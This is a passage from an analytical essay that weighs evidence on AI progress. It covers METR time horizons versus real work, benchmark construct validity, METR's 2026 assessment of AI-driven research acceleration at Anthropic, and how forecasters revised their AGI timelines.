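The rough curves above support Naam if the horizon is measured at 80% success, and his critics if it is measured at 50%. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter, while the implied 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. Agents improved much more on long tasks than the 80% figures suggest.

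The 80% result is also less robust than the 50% result. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly have moved. A worse result on long tasks lengthens the 80% horizon because it makes the curve steeper. Errors in the estimated task lengths would shorten it, because they mix easier and harder tasks together and so flatten the curve. Naam also had figures for shorter tasks, so his estimate should be steadier than this one, but it covers only a few months at one company. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

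A few months is a short time in which to detect a difference in pace. If benchmark horizons double every B months and real-work horizons every R months, then after *m* months the ratio between them has grown by a factor of:

2^(*m*/B − *m*/R)

If task length doubles every four months on benchmarks and every six months in real work, the ratio between the two doubles in a year but grows by only 26% between June and October. A modest change in what researchers asked for could produce or hide a shift of that size.

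To separate the two possibilities, someone would need to hold the tasks fixed. OpenAI could keep a random sample of old requests, along with the code as it stood at the time, and give the same sample to every new model. People who know the code could do some of the tasks to measure how long they take and find out which are impossible. METR would have to test the same models on its own suite, once the suite has enough long tasks. If the ratio stayed near its starting value over several releases, at both 50% and 80%, the gap would be constant. If the ratio kept growing on the same tasks, changes in delegation couldn't be the reason. The data would also help with estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which depend on what agents can do unaided.

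### When "it measures the wrong thing" is a finding

Anyone can say that a test measures the wrong thing, and for most benchmarks that's a reasonable suspicion. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures justify initial doubt, but they aren't evidence against any particular test. The review stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it doesn't include METR's suite.

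Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes what evidence about a particular test would look like. He borrows from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, psychologists who argued in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. Researchers should write the network down before they build the test, and then check whether the scores fit it. For the ability to carry out long tasks, the main checks would be:

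- **Content:** the tasks represent the whole ability, including its untidy parts.
- **Agreement:** another test of long tasks, built independently, ranks models in much the same way.
- **Prediction:** models with longer horizons succeed more often at real work.
- **Distinctness:** the scores don't follow abilities that should have nothing to do with it.

A known weakness of METR's suite is that it leaves out tasks that software can't score. The evidence on how well it predicts performance in real work is mixed. Success rates at OpenAI rose as benchmark horizons did, so the horizon seems to track something real, but the number of hours it gives is wrong.

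When scores and expectations disagree, the test, the theory behind the network, or both may be wrong, which Freiesleben recognises as the Duhem problem. He thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, because they have only begun to validate benchmarks properly. That seems sensible when the benchmark is compared with something well established. Here, METR's suite is compared with an AI classifier's estimates of success and task length, which have had less outside scrutiny than the suite. The theory could also be wrong, because length may be a poor measure of difficulty in real work, where agents succeed three times as often at monitoring a run as at writing certain kinds of code.

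The close relation between METR's horizon and the Epoch index is limited support for either, because larger models do better on nearly everything, so two tests can rise together without measuring the same ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from scores often measure model size instead. His alternative separates size from ability and better predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks. A more demanding test of METR's horizon would be whether it predicts performance on real work among models of similar size or with similar general scores.

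Bean and colleagues also recommend studying the errors. If models fail because they lack the ability being tested, the test is working as intended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment that included such an analysis. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The team then spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and found that the agents abandoned promising directions because of poor data, rarely changed course, and stopped with over half their budget unspent. These are failures of research judgement, which short tasks with automatic scoring hardly test. The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had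 written the work. But it does identify the missing ability, unlike a general objection that real work is messy.

By these standards, critics have good evidence that METR's hours overstate the length of tasks agents can reliably do inside an AI company. They haven't yet shown that the overstatement is growing, or how large it is once the same kind of person supplies the human times.

| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Separately testable? | What did the test find? | Applied to welcome results too? | Predicted anything new? |
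|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark leaves out the mess of real work | Yes, by METR and Epoch AI in 2025 | Yes, by giving the same models both kinds of task | Far shorter horizons at OpenAI and Google, though the measurements differ in other ways too | Not clearly, since it also weakens low scores on artificial puzzles | Yes, that agents would do worse on company tasks, and they did |
| METR's human times come from people new to the code | Yes, METR had acknowledged it | Yes, by timing newcomers and experts on the same tasks | Perhaps a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of three or four | Rarely, since it also shrinks a 16-hour horizon to under two hours of an expert's work | No |
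| Researchers now give agents harder tasks | Yes, OpenAI reported the shift in September, before Naam's November analysis | Yes, by giving old tasks to new models | Unchecked, and more monitoring would have had the opposite effect | Yes, OpenAI warned that the mix may explain part of the rise in success | Yes, that success would rise faster on a fixed set of tasks, which remains unchecked |
| The developers in the 2025 trial hadn't learned the tools | No | Yes, by testing experienced users | One experienced user was faster, and returning developers later seemed to be, but with better models | It applies only to failures | Yes, that the slowdown would fade with practice, which the second trial can't separate from better models |
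| The gap is constant, so it only delays the trend | In part, the AI 2027 team expected a gap | Yes, by following both horizons on fixed tasks | Unsettled, since OpenAI's figures fit it at 50% success but not at 80% | Yes, it also delays any date drawn from a high benchmark score | Yes, that both horizons will double at the same pace, which remains unchecked |

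## METR's November 2026 report on the pace of progress at Anthropic

Success rates on single tasks don't show how much AI speeds up a company's research as a whole. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate that progress had doubled in speed comes largely from benchmark scores that others can dispute. The 80% figure is a judgment, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind it.

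### Eleven weeks inside the company

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The team interviewed about 15 staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and documents about research that Claude had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

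In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

### The measured rise

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

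Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, affect this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models in the comparison gives 1.4. Since the estimate is the recent pace of progress divided by the earlier pace, an unusually slow early period would raise it just as a fast recent one would. If Anthropic's earlier progress had been 25% faster, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 1.5.

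METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its overall conclusion. It estimated that the pace was about twice the old one for well-specified tasks, and wrote that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. Most of the staff on the project accepted this, but some disagreement remained.

### How METR got from faster progress to AI as the cause

METR first considered the simplest alternative explanation, training compute. Anthropic was using more compute, but its use wasn't growing any faster than before, so METR was confident that compute didn't explain the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), METR then considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had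 lasted.

The timing also fits, since progress sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In interviews, staff said AI mainly assists human researchers, although METR saw signs that Claude would soon contribute more on its own.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. METR (2026) had been just as critical in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing.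 In METR's 2025 trial, programmers had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

METR offered the 80% figure as a guess with a lot of uncertainty. It doesn't follow from any of the above, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted, so outsiders can't retrace the calculation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double overall progress. She works at METR, but she wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

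1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. The factor is 1 + 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of past progress that came from algorithms. This is 3 if the share was half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to get through 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as much work.
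3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

She points out that this is close to the figure of 12 times in the polls. The match is some reassurance that METR's two conclusions are compatible, but a Slack poll is weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up. Kwa (2026), also at METR, reached a smaller estimate from different data. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed even with this smaller estimate.

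### A short-timeline model fails by being too slow

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply an AI-caused pace of 1.7 times the historical one. The simplest way to get there is to take 80% of the extra progress:

AI-caused pace = 1 + (AI's share of the acceleration) × (total pace − 1)

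With a total pace of 1.9, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The result changes a great deal with either input:

| Total pace | If AI caused 80% of the acceleration | If AI caused 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The group had published forecasts from its model less than three months earlier. Even in the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance of an AI-caused pace of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. A pace of 1.7 is also about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had considered far too fast.

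Lifland and colleagues blamed their own model, though they could have defended it by doubting METR's 80% figure. They examined both its parameters and its structure but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The first possible problem they list concerns AI that comes close to fully automating coding. They wrote quickly and warned that their new calculations might contain errors.

They did keep the old model and its ranges of parameter values for one of their new forecasts. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about as much as METR estimated. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a May 2026 in which AI was making progress only 1.2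 times as fast, because most of the futures that reach 1.7 by November are then speeding up more slowly.

Filtering is a legitimate use of Bayes' theorem if the model is right and one of its less likely futures has happened. But a result the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the model. If its structure is wrong, the few surviving futures may match November's figure by luck and predict February poorly.

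The group therefore also used simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that Claude has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff-reported productivity gives mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but most rely on recent data from Anthropic, and the last relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

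Their forecasts had changed a lot, and METR's report was the largest single reason. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now every author thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The short-timeline group's model predicted too little acceleration, and a long-timeline forecaster would presumably have predicted even less. If METR is right, the result therefore favours the group's core hypothesis but reduces confidence in its ability to calculate dates from that hypothesis.

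### A one-off jump, or a company catching up

80,000 Hours reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the AECI scores could have another explanation. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to produce a one-time jump in ability. Without that jump, the underlying pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. Even if AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have raised the pace to only 1.32 times the old one, well below the figure that refuted the AI Futures model.

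thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that one could describe the public models as a jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. They do count against a return to the old pace. They don't rule out Ord's milder claim that the jump makes a real acceleration look larger than it is. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a different answer, that METR's conclusion rests mainly on the redacted evidence and not on the scores. He may be right, but this defends the conclusion with the part that Ord can't examine.

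METR itself also raised the possibility that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, which could explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look relatively worse than they were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

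Still, OpenAI's best models don't show a doubling on the public index. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a score of 128.8. OpenAI's top score then rose by about 17 points a year to reach 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 16 points a year to reach 167 with GPT-6 Astra. This comparison rests on three models and leaves out anything OpenAI hasn't released. But OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so anyone who credits AI with doubling Anthropic's pace should explain why OpenAI's scores show no similar speedup.

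Epoch AI found that two separate trends best fit scores on several measures, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before Anthropic had a reasoning model, so some of the later acceleration could also come from comparing a period of reasoning models with one that was partly without them.

### Did the money do it?

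The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Inputs have grown, since rising revenue pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

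This doesn't directly contradict METR, which made a confident claim only about the growth of training compute. Companies also spend money on experiments, data, staff and running AI agents. METR looked at several of these, but outsiders can't see how it weighed them.

The two views may also differ partly because the credit each cause gets depends on which we add first, as it did with Astra and its harness. In an invented example, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.5, extra spending alone would have raised it to 1.2, and the two together raised it to 1.9. The combined gain is more than the sum of the separate gains because agents can run more experiments when there is more compute. If we add AI first, it gets 0.5 of the extra 0.9, or 56%. If we add spending first, AI gets 0.7, or 78%. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement while one says that AI caused nearly 80%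 of the acceleration and the other says that spending explains almost half.

What happens when an input stops growing matters more for a forecast than the order does. If Anthropic's pace depends on spending more each year, it will slow down when investors or chip factories can't keep up, unless better models can make up for the shortfall.

### Progress on tests that are easy to mark

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration partly because the AECI consists largely of tasks with answers that software or an expert can check. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had predicted that AI would improve fastest on software tasks that are easy to verify. A doubling on such an index could therefore accompany a smaller change in research that requires judgment. Naam's analysis of agents' success on company tasks is consistent with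 this.

METR also gives a reason to think an index might understate progress. Scores on maths benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, yet AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index can miss further progress once models answer most of its questions correctly. METR discusses both possible errors, so its construct-validity objection is less selective than most such objections to benchmark scores.

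### What outsiders can't test

METR published the AECI trend, so Ord could question it and propose another curve, and other people could check whether his curve fitted. Outsiders can't test the evidence about causes this way, because Anthropic redacted it. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than METR would like.

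By Mayo's standard, the 80% figure hasn't yet passed a severe test that others can inspect. That isn't evidence that it is too high or too low. A reader who trusts METR should still move their own estimate towards it, though less far than if a second group had looked at the same data and reached a similar number.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the redactions on the day of publication. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its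 own analysis.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the figure was above or below two mattered to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. The second condition is much weaker than a finding that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

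Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and in September it found no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR got a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

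The September finding and METR's estimate are closer than they sound. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The pace of progress can increase a lot without doubling, and a doubling can be too recent to count as sustained. METR also had scores for a model that was still in training in September.

In its early November filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The later filing establishes how Anthropic applies its policy, but not how much of the acceleration AI caused.

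### What to look for in 2027

Each explanation implies something different about the coming year:

- If AI is the main cause and its effect compounds, Anthropic's pace should keep rising above twice the old one, even if spending grows no faster. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI should also take over most of the research itself in 2027.
- If Mythos was a one-off jump, scores should rise at about 1.4 times the old pace until another unusually large training run.
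- If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should fall towards that of its rivals once it has drawn level.
- If spending and other inputs did most of the work, the pace should follow them, and companies that spend similar amounts should speed up by similar amounts.
- If the index mainly reflects tasks that are easy to check, scores should keep climbing while agents' success on a fixed set of real research tasks improves more slowly.

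Epoch's public index could help test the first three, since it covers all the leading companies, but it would take several models, and probably most of 2027, to distinguish a pace of 1.9 times Anthropic's old one from a pace of 1.4 times. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the faster of the two would be only 3.75 points ahead after six months and 7.5 points ahead after a year. Epoch's range for a single model, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, is about 4.4 points either way.

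The AECI alone can't show how much of Anthropic's progress came from AI and how much from spending. To separate the two, Anthropic would need to publish yearly figures for training compute, experiment compute, headcount and the cost of running its agents alongside the index. It would be better still to run an experiment in which some research teams use Anthropic's newest model and others use an older one, with the same compute budget, and compare how much each team improves a model. Anthropic could publish the difference without revealing the improvements themselves.

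| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Separately testable? | What did the test find? | Applied to welcome results too? | Predicted anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Yes, short-timeline forecasters expected it, but later | Yes, by giving teams different models and equal compute | METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but most of its other evidence is withheld | Yes, METR also discounted the staff's very high estimates | Yes, that the pace will keep rising, which remains unchecked |
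| Mythos was a one-off jump | In part, people had suggested it about the public models | Yes, by following later models | The unreleased models count against a return to the old pace, but not against Ord's 1.4 | Not clearly, since earlier jumps from large training runs would need the same allowance | Yes, a slower rise after Mythos, which remains unchecked |
| Anthropic was catching up | Not clearly | Yes, by comparing it with rivals | The estimate falls to 1.4 with other companies included, but Tadepalli's check supported METR | In part, it also makes Anthropic's earlier slow progress a poor guide to AI in general | Yes, that the pace will fall to that of its rivals, which remains unchecked |
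| Spending and other inputs did much of it | In general, since both camps already counted compute as a cause of progress | Yes, with yearly figures for each input | Unsettled, because METR's confident finding covers only training compute | Yes, inputs also explain much of the earlier progress | Yes, that the pace will follow spending, which remains unchecked |
| The index covers only well-specified tasks | Yes, Redwood Research expected the fastest gains on such tasks | Yes, by giving successive models the same real research tasks | Unchecked for this rise | Yes, METR also thinks the index sometimes misses real progress | Yes, that success at real research will rise more slowly, which remains unchecked |
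| The AI Futures model underestimated the effect of partly automated research | No, its authors proposed this after it failed | In part, by measuring the speed-up at each level of automation | No firm conclusion yet | Yes, they revised a model that supported their own camp | Yes, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which remains unchecked |

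## Which forecasters changed their dates

After METR's November report, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner. If forecasters on both sides explained away every surprising result, their probabilities would stay the same. To check this, we have to compare forecasts the same people made about the same milestone at different times.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that several newspapers compared the year its members had once thought most likely with a median from a newer model. The two can differ even within one forecast. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still expect AGI to come later, because the chances for all the later years add up to more than half.

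| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | Transformative AI by 2036 | Over 10% (2021) | About 20% (July 2022) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI, median date | 2027 (January 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | AGI, median date | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, median date | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
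| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder, median date | Early 2032 (January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 (before METR's report) | 2027 (November 2026) |

In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

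Everyone in the table changed their dates, though only people who publish dated forecasts can have a record of doing so. The first row matters most for the long-timeline side. In 2021 Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he thought people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, tests of competition maths and general knowledge. He roughly doubled his probability for 2036 and moved his median to about 2050, when he could have blamed leaked answers or doubted that the tests measured much.

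### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. He attributed the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work, but suspected that the slowdown in pre-training had made him more receptive to it.

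If we take 2028 to mean the middle of the year, as the group does, his median shifted later by about two and a half years between February 2025 and January 2026. The passage of time alone would explain only about 11 months of that, so most of the shift was a change of mind.

Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model. He also cited "downlift", apparently a reference to METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, a result that favoured the long-timeline camp.

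In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before then. If METR's November 2026 estimate is right, this revision went in the wrong direction.

The group began to reverse course in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for moving the Automated Coder dates one to two years earlier. METR had published a new version of its time horizon that showed faster progress, and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

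He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace, which is over a third of the total change in his forecast. The reduction is smaller if the doublings get faster, as his model allows. This change is harder to check than the others. Opus 4.6 affected his forecast twice, first by extending the trend and then by leading him to lower the requirement. That may be reasonable if the model was more useful in practice than its score suggested, but a sceptic could use the same kind of argument to raise the requirement after a disappointing model.

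In August the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't depend on time horizons. One extrapolates revenue. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, by assuming that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date in the spring of 2028. He thought 1.04, from METR's second trial of programmers, was close to the lowest plausible value for present uplift. Starting from 1.04 gives about 44 months and a date in the spring of 2030. Assuming a doubling time of ten months has a similar effect. Someone who doubts the companies' claims about productivity but accepts that uplift is growing this fast would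 therefore get a date only about two years later using the same method.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. Its members admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose the numbers without looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the simpler uplift model's results before he set his.

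METR's November report then brought the dates forward again, and other people updated too. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how AI could speed up its own development, says he updated strongly towards shorter timelines but gives no dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and complains that many people were only correcting their earlier failure to update. He asks why they needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about themselves.

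This criticism is fair to anyone who expected the report to confirm the companies' claims, because they should have changed their dates before reading it. It's less fair to someone who doubted those claims and gave an independent check more weight. But the reversals suggest that forecasts like these are less precise than a single date implies. In less than two years, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved several years later and then several years earlier.

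### How AI 2027 scored

AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions for its authors to check them against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assigns each one a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also grew more slowly than predicted, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The group reported that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's original graph, which contained an error.

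The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%. The authors instead averaged the category scores, which gives 58–66%, because they considered computing power a poor guide to ability.

They then used the pace to adjust the forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

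By August 2026 they had raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the old predictions from the calculation, including mid-2025 benchmark predictions such as the one that failed on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and they admitted this had not happened. Their largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which hadn't risen according to one survey. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. This excuses an unwelcome result by questioning the measure's construct validity, and they offered no separate evidence that the measure was at fault.

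In February they had also named the figures they would watch next. AI 2027 forecasts annual revenue of $55 billion for the leading company at the end of 2026, and its timelines model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $55 billion by September, but the time horizon looks out of reach. The longest measured 80% horizon was about four hours, a thirtieth of that length, and would have to double five more times to reach it. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so the true shortfall is probably smaller, but a forecaster who cites the revenue should also mention the horizon.

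### What the sceptics committed themselves to

In March 2025 a writer on an online forum published a "bear case", which expected that no known method would lead to AGI. The writer predicted that reinforcement learning would turn language models into reliable tools for certain fixed tasks but wouldn't generalise far beyond work that is easy to check. The writer thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2030 and might take until well into the 2030s. Readers added their own probabilities, including 60% and about 70%, but the writer gave none for the individual predictions, so it is hard to tell how wrong any one of them would have to be to count against the whole case.

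The writer and a commenter with shorter timelines found a disagreement that later results could test. Both considered the ability to stay on track through long, varied tasks the key to AGI. The commenter thought models had been improving at this and would continue to, while the writer expected each increase in task length to require much more computation. The time horizons METR measures have since risen from about an hour to at least 16 hours, which favours the commenter, at least on tasks that software can score. The evidence is less clear for everyday work inside companies, where the writer had expected models to struggle. The writer therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about programming but may still be right about less tidy work.

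The writer's reaction to METR's benchmark shows how flexible an explanation can be. Before looking at the benchmark, the writer expected to find something that made the models look better than they were: leaked problems, tasks chosen for simplicity, hints in the prompts or unrealistically tidy conditions. The conditions were unrealistically tidy, as METR acknowledged. That criticism is sound, but being right about one fault out of four isn't much of a success. If each fault had an independent 50% chance of affecting any given benchmark, someone checking for all four would find at least one 94% of the time.

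In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks for a bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film, mastering a new video game within hours and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Because the list and deadline are fixed, neither man can explain away the result by choosing a convenient definition of AGI later, though judges will still have to decide what counts as success. Until the deadline, the bet can't show whether either of them has changed his mind.

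Other well-known sceptics are harder to place in a table of dates. François Chollet told people to revise their intuitions after o3, which is a real concession but doesn't give a new probability. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. That is a claim about methods, so it could still be true after any number of high scores, and even if AGI arrived early by another method.

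Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought in October 2025 that AGI was another decade away, and that by December he was comparing the new coding agents to a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. He had changed his mind about those agents, but his remarks were about programming, so we can't tell from them whether he still expected AGI to take a decade. Naam makes a similar distinction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calls many forecasters' past predictions "stunningly accurate" but thinks these forecasters overestimate what agents can do in real work.

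### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd looked back over 18 months and compared a wider range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He started with his own March 2025 article, then turned to questions he had answered as a member of LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and added other published forecasts. LEAP puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

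| Question | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
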